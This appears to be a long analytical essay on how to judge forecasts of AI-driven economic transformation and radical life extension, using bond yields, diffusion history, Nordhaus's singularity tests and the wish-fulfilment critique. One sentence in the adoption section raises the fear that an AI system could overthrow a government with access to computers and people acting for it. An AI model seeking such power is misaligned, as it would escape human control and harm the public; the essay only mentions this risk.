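TAME, a proposed trial of metformin against several diseases of old age, shows why a lack of money can reveal little about the science. Interest in the drug grew after a 2014 British study found that diabetics who took it lived slightly longer than similar people without diabetes. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York led the group that designed the trial. Its estimated cost is $50 million to $75 million, an amount the big data-centre builders borrow every couple of hours.

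Drug companies normally pay for trials of this size because they can then sell the drug under patent for years. But the patents on metformin ran out long ago, and a month's supply costs a few dollars. If a company paid for the trial, its competitors would benefit too. Charities and governments would have to pay instead, and they haven't provided enough. Hevolution, a Saudi-backed foundation, made a preliminary agreement in 2022 to help. It had planned to spend up to $1 billion a year on ageing, but by early 2025 it had committed about $400 million in total. At the end of 2025, ten years after Barzilai's group met the FDA, TAME had not enrolled its first participant.

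Companies would stay away from metformin whether or not it slowed ageing, so their absence is almost no evidence about whether it works. The reluctance of public funders might be a little more informative, because they don't need a profit and the scientific case has weakened. A Danish team repeated the British comparison in 2022 and did not find the survival advantage. The US government's mouse-testing programme found no clear gain in lifespan from metformin alone. There is still a good argument for running the trial, because a success would show companies how to test an ageing drug.

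### Promises that come true because people believe them

Sociologists who study expectations have described how a promise can turn into an obligation. In the 1990s, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente called this the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise a result to win funding, and the funder writes the promise into the plan as a target. Rivals who fear falling behind then adopt the same target. By then, many people are working to make the promise come true, including some who doubted it at first.

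Moore's law is the best example. It held partly because chip makers used it as what Nordmann calls a road map. A new generation of chips needs better lenses, chemicals and factory machines at the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready three years before the others. From the 1990s, chip makers published detailed plans of what each part of the process had to achieve and by when, so everyone could aim for the same date. The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore stronger evidence of what a well-organised industry can do than of a natural pace of technology that forecasters can predict from past trends.

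A shared target still can't overcome physical limits. In the early 2000s, Intel expected its chips to reach 10 gigahertz within the decade. Overheating stopped them at around 4 gigahertz in 2004, despite the money and engineers available, and typical chips are not much faster now.

Forecasts of superintelligence could be partly self-fulfilling in the same way, by attracting money that buys computers and brings the date forward. They could also attract money without coming true. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses the AI industry of a "culture of overstating and overpromising". Companies do have an incentive to exaggerate, but Todd's scoring of company leaders suggests that their exaggerations have mostly been about timing.

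Nordmann sees a deeper problem in trust between disciplines. Experts are quick to doubt grand claims in their own field but have to take claims from other fields on trust, and so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". The Human Brain Project, which began five years after Nordmann wrote, fits this description well. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a working simulation of the human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists, the people best placed to judge the claim, signed an open letter of protest. The project changed its leaders and narrowed its aims. By the time it ended in 2023, it had received about €600 million from the EU and produced useful brain atlases and computing tools, but no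 simulated human brain.

### Why interest rates should rise before an explosion

A more trustworthy signal would be a price set by people who gain nothing from making AI sound exciting. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose the interest rate on long-term government bonds. Their argument goes like this:

1. An extra dollar matters less to people when they are richer.
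2. People who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years therefore have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow.
3. People who expect AI to kill everyone in ten years also have less reason to save.
4. Less saving and more borrowing push up interest rates on loans that run past the expected date.

The relevant rate is the real interest rate, meaning what a lender earns after inflation. The simplest version of the theory, which assumes that people know the future for certain, is

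r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is how strongly people prefer having things now. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to move spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, so a 2% chance of extinction each year would add about two points to the rate.

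Real investors aren't certain of anything. Suppose they think there is a probability p that growth will jump from 1% to 30% a year in four years' time. After ten years, people would then be about 4.5 times as rich as they would have been otherwise, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth 4.5 times less to them. The real rate on a ten-year bond becomes

r = 2% − (1/10) × ln(1 − p + p/4.5)

| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
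|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 17% |

If investors as a group saw a 50% chance of explosive growth, the effect on interest rates would be easy to see. But a 10% chance would raise rates by less than a percentage point, and ordinary economic news often moves them by that much.

Chow and his coauthors tested whether growth and interest rates are connected in practice using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose yields measure real rates directly. They found that when real rates were higher, growth over the next ten to twenty years tended to be faster. They also found that rates rose with growth expectations in surveys covering 89 countries. The surveys are better evidence because the long-range bond comparisons have very few independent observations. The American bond data begin in 1999, so the twenty-year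 comparison has only four starting years, and their twenty-year periods almost completely overlap. The data also include no growth rates close to 30%.

The link could also break if growth brings new goods that people badly want, because money may then stay just as valuable to them when they are richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises this objection, arguing that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and his coauthors accept this exception, and a rejuvenation treatment would fit it. Someone who expected to be able to buy thirty more healthy years in 2040 would have a strong reason to save. A forecast of radical life extension could therefore push interest rates down, and the test would fail for anyone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing.

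Uncertainty can lower rates too. A worker who thinks AI will either enrich everyone or take their job has a reason to save in case they lose it. Rates could also stay flat if people care only about how their income compares with their neighbours', or if investors don't expect the change.

### What interest rates show now

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post in January 2023, when long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. The ten-year US real rate has roughly doubled since then. It was 2.78% on 23 November 2026, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903% on 19 November, the highest rate at such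 an auction since July 2002.

The simple model above would translate the past year's rise into about a 12% chance of explosive growth if AI had caused all of it, but AI probably didn't. The ECB attributes higher long-term yields to inflation and worries about government debt. In mid-November, the ten-year real rate jumped by a quarter of a point in four trading days while expected inflation barely moved. Another German report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes that jump to expectations of a tougher Federal Reserve.

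Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. Dolan thinks bond markets may be adjusting to huge AI investment and faster productivity growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. If the AI boom had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too. The test is clever, but it covers only one week, and other news could have cancelled the effect.

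AI could also raise interest rates even if nobody expects superintelligence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real rates around the world by increasing the demand for capital. A company that borrows $50 billion to build data centres pushes rates up today even if the data centres later prove worthless.

Comparing bonds of different lengths is slightly more informative. In the simple model, a 10% chance of explosive growth adds 0.8 points to the ten-year rate but less than half as much to the thirty-year rate, because a bond with a 10% chance of becoming nearly worthless loses at most about 10% of its price, which is very little per year over thirty years. Fear or hope of an explosion should therefore raise rates most at around ten years. Actual real rates rise steadily, from 2.58% for five years to 2.78% for ten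 and 3.19% for thirty. Investors usually demand extra interest for longer loans, which could hide a small effect but probably not a large one.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released new models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Taken at face value, the drop means that the releases made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of either extinction or extreme abundance. Researchers can't use bond prices to distinguish between those last two, because money would stop mattering in both.

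The result is surprising, and 15 dates is a small sample. One of them is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Investors frightened by the collapse were buying government bonds, which pushed yields down for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi allow for other news in their statistical tests, but they have to assume that release dates are effectively random.

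Current rates are good evidence that most bond investors don't expect explosive growth within a few years. They may still be wrong, as most AI forecasters have been since 2022. But those forecasters predicted the wider economy much better than they predicted what AI could do, and bonds depend on the economy. The ten-year real rate in America reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. A decade of weak growth followed, so even a large rise in rates would not prove that investors had foreseen faster growth.

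### What a crash in AI shares would show

The Bank of England warned in its November report that AI companies are financing their expansion in ways that are "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If one company can't pay its debts, its lenders, suppliers and customers may all lose money at once. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies have over $4 trillion in debts and other commitments, including leases and guarantees that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion in value and later recovered part of it.

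The Bank's warning is about who would lose money, not what AI will be able to do. In July, it said that the expected profits behind AI share prices depended on whether enough infrastructure is built, whether finance remains available and how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI. A problem with any of these could cause a crash even while AI kept improving. *AI mania can’t survive higher interest rates* (The Business Times) argues that higher rates alone might be enough. Competition could also cause a crash, because if several companies sell equally good AI and keep cutting their prices, customers will get most of the benefit and shareholders very little. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has said that AI may well raise productivity across whole economies, but that this doesn't mean every company will win (TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*).

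The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Over the same period, the share of American adults using the internet rose from about half to nearly 60%. Investors had been wrong about which companies would profit and how soon, but broadly right about the technology.

A crash would still affect forecasts by cutting off money for computers. If half the funding comes from outside the companies and that half disappeared, spending would fall by about half. New computing power has been doubling about every nine months, so a halving would return it to its level nine months earlier. The delay would be modest if growth then resumed, but a funding shortage lasting several years would seriously undermine forecasts for the early 2030s.

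A fall in a company's share price is better evidence about a technology when a test of that technology causes it. Unity Biotechnology, a California company, was developing treatments to clear worn-out cells. In 2020, its treatment for arthritic knees did no better than a placebo, and the company lost more than half its market value. Investors were reacting to direct evidence about the treatment, although one failure in knees is far from enough to refute the whole approach. The equivalent for AI would be a crash after several very expensive new models turned out hardly better than the old ones, or after large numbers of customers cancelled because the systems didn't do the work.

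## Does a working technology change society quickly?

A technology can sell well for decades before it changes how much an economy produces. Predictions that AI will transform the economy by 2030, or that most people will live to 120 by 2060, are partly predictions about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to ordinary use.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

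Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and practical electric motors were on sale within a few years. Yet in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed 50% around 1919 and reached about 80% by 1929.

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in 1990 by comparing it with the productivity figures. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by about 0.3% a year from 1909 to 1919, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors.

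The delay came mostly from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors. The whole system had to run even when only one machine was in use.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when every machine had its own small motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines in the order the work required and cranes overhead where the shafts used to be. But the owner had to build a new factory, often while the old one still had years of use left, and engineers and foremen had to learn to run it.

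Electricity did transform manufacturing, but later than 1910, the date an optimist might have predicted in 1900. Productivity figures were still flat in 1915, and a sceptic who concluded from them that the change would never come would have been proved wrong within ten years.

Some technologies spread faster. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and more than half of American adults had a smartphone by 2013. A phone buyer doesn't have to rebuild anything, so the delay depends a lot on how much else has to change.

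### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity, but to take decades to do so. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products built on them, people's decisions to use those products, and the slower changes in institutions that follow. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan organizes this process into four stages.

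| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generators, alternating current | Language models |
| Products | Motors and appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Motors turning the old shafts | Programmers learning to supervise agents |
| Adaptation | New factories designed around small motors | Possibly custom software for every team |

Narayanan thinks the last stage, adaptation, takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. For example, he guesses that if agents could write huge programs without bugs, companies might make their own software instead of buying it, and the software industry would have to reorganise.

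Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. The American health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Other delays have less to do with caution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

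Unreliability also holds back adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan says the tests his team examined don't distinguish between the two. By his team's measures, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

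Programming shows why speeding up one task may not increase output much. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is working out what customers need, testing the result and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

Capability and diffusion should be scored separately. In the same lecture, in July 2026, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he called this a hypothesis and allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. Within months, AI solved five of the ten most-discussed open problems in mathematics. That counts heavily against his view of AI creativity, at least where a computer can check the answer, but it does not affect his view of diffusion.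 Defector observes that the new proofs make no difference to most people's lives.

### How much people use AI

People still disagree about whether AI is spreading fast or slowly, partly because the two sides measure different things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. According to the figures Todd used to score forecasts, AI was helping with 5.7% of work by late 2025.

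Suppose AI makes workers 25% more productive while they are using it. Used for 5.7% of working hours, it would raise output per hour across the economy by about 1.4%, or roughly half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT appeared. American labour productivity grew by about 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since the Second World War. AI could have contributed meaningfully to that growth without anyone being able to distinguish its effect from other causes.

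By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is extraordinary for two young companies but only about 0.1% of world output.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is selective. They reasonably object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, since many people try a new product once out of curiosity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that growth then slowed, with only 200 million users a year later. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, a month after the guide came out, so the slowdown was temporary. Their figures on how people use AI are stronger evidence. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion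 rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

AI has changed employment less than headlines suggest. There are more radiologists now, despite Hinton's prediction, and Narayanan reports that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI nearly matched them a decade ago. He also found that companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers were under financial pressure anyway.

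But averages can hide an early effect on beginners. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used payroll records to report in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of this, but employers who want fewer workers would probably start by not hiring new ones.

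### Could AI do the work of adoption?

The best reason to think that the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI is that AI might be able to redesign an office, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, which would include managing other AI systems. He suggests that a company could automate any remaining work by paying people to record themselves doing it and training the next model on the recordings.

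In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) believes that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but he also says that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Mounk interviews the philosopher Dan Williams, who expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't mean AI is a normal technology.

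How much time AI could save depends on what work adoption involves. An AI system could write the code that connects it to a hospital's old records, train the staff and draw up a new schedule. But people would have to decide to let it sign the contract, accept legal liability or vote to change the law. If AI made three-quarters of the work instantaneous, a forty-year transition would take ten years. That would be very fast by historical standards but still too slow for an economic transformation by 2028.

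New companies could speed up change further. A firm that starts with AI agents has no old departments to reorganise, just as a manufacturer building its first plant in 1920 had no steam shafts to tear out. Established firms would then have to adapt or lose customers. This works well in software and advertising, but much less well in hospitals or electricity supply, where newcomers need licences and expensive equipment.

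Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. In their guide, they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. They doubt that AI will do this soon. In *At a glance*, they list an August 2026 essay whose two case studies found that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

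Slow adoption can refute a forecast that AI will transform work or double economic growth by a certain year, but not a forecast that superintelligence will exist by then. An AI company can build a system and use it for its own research before the rest of the economy changes. Electric motors similarly worked in 1890, well before most factories used them. Slow adoption also offers little comfort to someone who fears, as Christiano does, that an AI system could overthrow a government. Such a system would need access to computers and people willing to act on its behalf, but it wouldn't need to be widely adopted.

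### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth. He defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. He illustrated what would be new about it with an aeroplane, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit.

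In his model, growth can explode even if technology improves at a constant rate. What matters is how easily machines replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ:

capital's income ÷ workers' income = constant × (effective machines per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so adding machines makes human work relatively scarcer and raises its share of income. If σ is above 1, machines' share grows, and the economy increasingly consists of machines producing more machines. In Nordhaus's example, growth starts to accelerate once capital's share passes 80%.

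*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog discussion of the work, describes a simulation in which machines improve by 10% a year and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.25. The ratio of capital's share of income to labor's then rises with effective machinery per worker raised to the power of only 0.2. Capital received roughly 43% of American business income in the mid-2010s, and raising that to 80% would require about 4,200 times as much effective machinery per worker. At 10% a year, that would take almost 90 years, or somewhat less if the number of machines also grows.

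Nordhaus ran six tests on American data, mostly ending between 2012 and 2014.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do machines replace workers easily (σ above 1)? | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth accelerating? | Failed |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Passed, but over 100 years away |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Failed |
| Are computers and software a rising share of capital? | Passed, but over 100 years away |
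| Is productivity accelerating outside the computer industry? | Failed |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of computing. If other industries were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, their own productivity should have risen unexpectedly fast, but it didn't.

Newer data strengthen the two passes. Workers' share of American business income fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But capital's share has risen by only about three percentage points in a decade, and at that rate it would take more than a century to reach 80%. Furman's figure also measures spending on data centres, which counts as growth whether or not they later make anyone more productive.

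These tests are good evidence that an explosion hasn't started, but much weaker evidence about when one could. A similar test of productivity in 1915 would have missed the 1920s surge. The dates also depend heavily on σ. If AI made machines a far better substitute for people and σ rose to 5, the same calculation would give 22 years instead of almost 90. Data from before AI agents existed can't show what σ will be once they are common. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity* accepts the tests as some evidence against an early singularity, but doubts parts of the model and points out that even a singularity a century away would be enormously important.

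Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of faster economic growth has already failed. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an essay in which he argued that the American economy could soon grow safely by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, it grew that fast only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

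Kurzweil replies that the statistics leave out free products. He estimates that social media gave Americans over $1 trillion of value in 2019 but brought in only $36 billion in advertising revenue. Even if the whole trillion had appeared since 2004, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, not enough to raise it from the usual 2% or so to 3.5%.

Elon Musk's forecast is bolder and easier to check. Around the start of 2026, he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, that is, by mid-2027. FAI calculated that a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the recent trend, while one at 5% would be unremarkable. Several quarters above 10% that weren't a recovery from a recession would be strong evidence that Musk was right.

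### A grandmother's lifetime

Nordmann argued from his family's experience that change has slowed. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. In 1924 she was one of the first in her neighbourhood to own a car. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. Computers had improved enormously, but he had watched men land on the moon "with little to come of it".

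The comparison's great strength is that Nordmann looks at how technology changed people's lives, while many of his opponents measure progress by counting transistors. A chip a million times faster may change a person's day less than the first electric light did.

But he chose the list himself, and one of his readers replied with dozens of inventions that had changed life since about 1957, including pacemakers, body scanners, mobile phones and cheap air travel. Another joked that the article's timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and asked what metric to use, which neither list specifies.

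He also uses different rules for the two lifetimes. His grandmother's list includes the spread of older inventions, such as the telephone and the light bulb, which were invented before she was born. For his own lifetime, he mostly counts what was new. By the rule he used for her, his list should also include the arrival of vaccines, electricity and antibiotics in most of the world's homes.

Nordmann gives one number, an 80% fall in child mortality in industrial countries during his grandmother's life. In West Germany, about 39 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year when he was born. By 2008 the German figure was under 4, a fall of about 90%. But more than 200 of every 1,000 German babies died in the 1880s, so an 80% fall from that level saved far more lives than the later fall. Worldwide, the share of children who died before the age of five fell from about a fifth in the mid-1950s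 to about 6% in 2008, mostly because of techniques that rich countries already had. In rich countries, the larger change probably came in his grandmother's lifetime, but for most of humanity it came in his own.

### Who would get a longer life?

A pill is easier to adopt than an electric motor because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. Twenty-five years after regulators approved the first statin, about a quarter of Americans over 40 were taking one. Newer drugs have spread faster. In a 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 12% of American adults said they had used a GLP-1 drug, although many had to pay for it themselves.

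Price would determine how quickly a treatment for ageing reached most people. Reprogramming treatments such as ER-100 are gene therapies, and Novartis launched the gene therapy Zolgensma at $2.1 million per patient in 2019. Giving every American over 65 a $2 million treatment would cost about $120 trillion, or four years of the country's output. A pill at $1,000 a year would cost about $60 billion annually, around 6% of what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, already spends. Some expensive medicines become cheap once patents expire, but a gene therapy that is hard to make might stay expensive for much longer.

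Insurance could delay the adoption of a treatment even if its price were moderate. American employers usually pay for health insurance until workers turn 65, when Medicare takes over. A private insurer would therefore pay for a treatment at 50 that prevented illness at 75, but Medicare would save the money. Countries where one public system covers people all their lives would have a stronger incentive to pay early.

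Life extension would also make pensions more expensive unless people worked longer. Someone who works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85 works two years for each year of retirement. To keep that ratio, someone who lived to 115 would have to work until 85. Voters sometimes oppose later retirement, even though it may be reasonable if people stay healthy. In 2023, France passed a law raising its pension age from 62 to 64 despite months of strikes, but parliament suspended the change two years later.

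Many people also say they don't want a much longer life. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would refuse treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120, while 38% would accept. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. About half thought such treatments would be bad for society, and two-thirds expected only the rich to get them.

The answers depend on what people imagine old age will be like. When Yael Donner and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans for a 2016 study and specified that people would stay mentally and physically healthy, about 80% wanted to live to at least 120. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so health may not explain the whole difference, but someone might understandably refuse thirty more years of frailty.

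People may also change their minds when a doctor offers them a real treatment. Hardly anyone refuses a blood-pressure pill for fear of living too long. Even if Pew's figures held, 38% of American adults is nearly 100 million people, enough customers for a drug company. The health-conscious people in Kurzweil's forecast would be the least likely to refuse. Public reluctance is therefore a weak objection to the forecast that some people will live much longer, though together with high prices it could keep average life expectancy from rising quickly.

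## Are these forecasts wish-fulfilment?

Most people who forecast a much longer life long for one, though many other people say they don't want it. Ray Kurzweil was 22 when his father, a conductor, died of a heart attack. In *More Everything Forever*, a book about the beliefs of Silicon Valley's leaders, Becker (2025) recounts that Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. Kurzweil expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father to produce a convincing copy of him.

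Someone who badly wants to undo a death may well overrate the chance of doing it. More generally, the wish-fulfilment charge is that people believe radical forecasts because they want them to be true.

### Who makes the charge

Nordmann calls extrapolations about brain signals and blood tests wishful thinking. His evidence is that they leave out obstacles, and he offers almost nothing about what anyone wished. He comes closest to a motive when he describes researchers on joint projects who "want desperately to believe" that their work will combine well with other people's. They are hoping for a successful project, which is a far more ordinary hope than eternal life. An extrapolation that ignores an obstacle is bad whatever its maker hoped for, so the word "wishful" adds little to his case.

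Richard Jones, a physicist, addresses the motive more directly. In 2016 he collected his essays in an e-book, *Against Transhumanism*. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In the full title of *Transhumanism*, his post announcing the book, Jones calls their ideas "technically wrong, ideologically suspect". He has blamed group-think and wishful thinking for their attachment to one vision of nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. He tentatively concludes that uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, is impossible in principle. But he is certain that nobody alive now will be uploaded, and he asks what comfort this leaves "for those fearing oblivion and the void", in a passage that Prisco (2016) quotes in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*.

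Other critics compare the forecasts with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the world as it is, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies to live in it. Geraci and Robinson say that engineers who promote immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". Thelot (2026) repeats the comparison in *The AI Apocalypse*. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot adds the psychological explanation that both religious and technological immortality may soothe the fear of death. She points out that this doesn't refute the singularity hypothesis, any more than it refutes religion.

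Becker makes the broadest accusation of wish-fulfilment. In an interview by Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he says that these ideas suit technology billionaires' financial interests and give them "moral absolution", a sense of meaning and a promise of escaping every limit, including death. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Becker's book, Jones broadly agrees and singles out the fear of death as the old-fashioned motive behind these ideas.

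Becker's stronger objections are technical and don't depend on anyone's motives. Kurzweil's famous chart shows the milestones of evolution and technology arriving faster and faster. Becker points out that it leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, germ theory and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. He doesn't think Kurzweil left them out on purpose. Recent events look larger and more numerous to anyone looking back, so a list of milestones drawn up in any century would probably seem to speed up towards the end. One of Becker's clearest examples of bias therefore comes from Kurzweil's place in history and needn't involve his hopes.

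### From a wish to a discount

Put as an argument, the charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters want the outcome.
2. Wanting an outcome makes people more confident that it will happen.
3. So forecasters' confidence is poor evidence that it will happen.

The conclusion follows well enough. Suppose all the other evidence gives a forecast a 10% chance of being right, and then an expert endorses it. How much the endorsement should raise that chance depends on how often the expert would endorse a false forecast.

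| Kind of expert | Chance of endorsing a true forecast | Chance of endorsing a false one | Probability after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Partly wishful | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Wholly wishful | 90% | 90% | 10% |

If an expert endorses a forecast only because they wish it were true, the endorsement is not evidence, and a forecast with a 10% probability stays at 10%. The probability would fall only if the expert were more likely to endorse false forecasts than true ones, and wishful thinking alone doesn't cause that. A charge of wish-fulfilment, like a poor track record, can therefore be a reason to give a forecaster's opinion no weight, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false.

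Rejecting a forecast because it began as a wish is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is to judge whether a claim is true by where the belief in it came from. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) compares today's AI leaders with the alchemists of Renaissance Prague, where the English wizard John Dee claimed to have turned mercury into gold in front of Emperor Rudolf II. Dee had every reason to want this to be true, and his word was not evidence for it. Yet in 1941 American physicists turned mercury into a very small amount of radioactive gold by bombarding it with neutrons. A courtier would have been right to refuse to lend Dee money, but wrong to conclude from the alchemists' greed that mercury could not become gold.

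C. S. Lewis thought critics should show that someone is wrong before explaining what led them to the error. Jones mostly keeps to that order. He argues that molecular-scale machines would have to work against the physics at that scale, and he uses wishful thinking to explain why people kept believing in them anyway.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief is the only evidence. Aubrey de Grey gives a 50% chance of longevity escape velocity by 2036. Nobody can derive that number from published data, so anyone who relies on it is trusting his judgment, and it matters a great deal whether his forecasts are consistently too optimistic. The origin of a calculation matters less, because someone with the opposite hopes can check it line by line.

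Most forecasts are somewhere in between. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the forecaster has already made choices that readers don't see, such as which earlier technologies to compare with the new one. In the comments under *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, one reader suggests classing superintelligence with religious predictions of the end of the world. Another replies that people pick the comparison that gives the answer they expect. That applies equally to Kurzweil, who compares medicine with computing. Readers can correct for this bias without knowing the forecaster's motives by trying other comparisons and seeing how much the answer changes.

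### Do wishes make people more confident?

The first premise is easy to support for many forecasters of life extension, because they openly say they want it. The second premise is a psychological claim that researchers have tested fairly often.

The most relevant evidence comes from Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers a set of questions, sees the group's answers and then has a chance to revise. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six of them. Panellists gave desirable events a higher probability than neutral ones and undesirable events a lower probability, a pattern called desirability bias. The bias shrank over successive rounds, though it didn't always disappear.

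That pattern doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. People work to bring about what they want, so desirable events may really be more likely, and a panellist may also come to like a future that already seems probable. But wish-fulfilment would be expected to produce the same pattern, and it appeared among experts following a careful procedure. If the whole panel hopes for the same thing, more rounds of discussion won't necessarily help.

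Specialists may be especially prone to wishful thinking. The economist Gunther Tichy reported in 2004 that, in a large Austrian Delphi study, the people who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic about their technologies. Their greater knowledge may give them good reasons for optimism, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on the subject, which complicates the usual advice to trust the person closest to the work.

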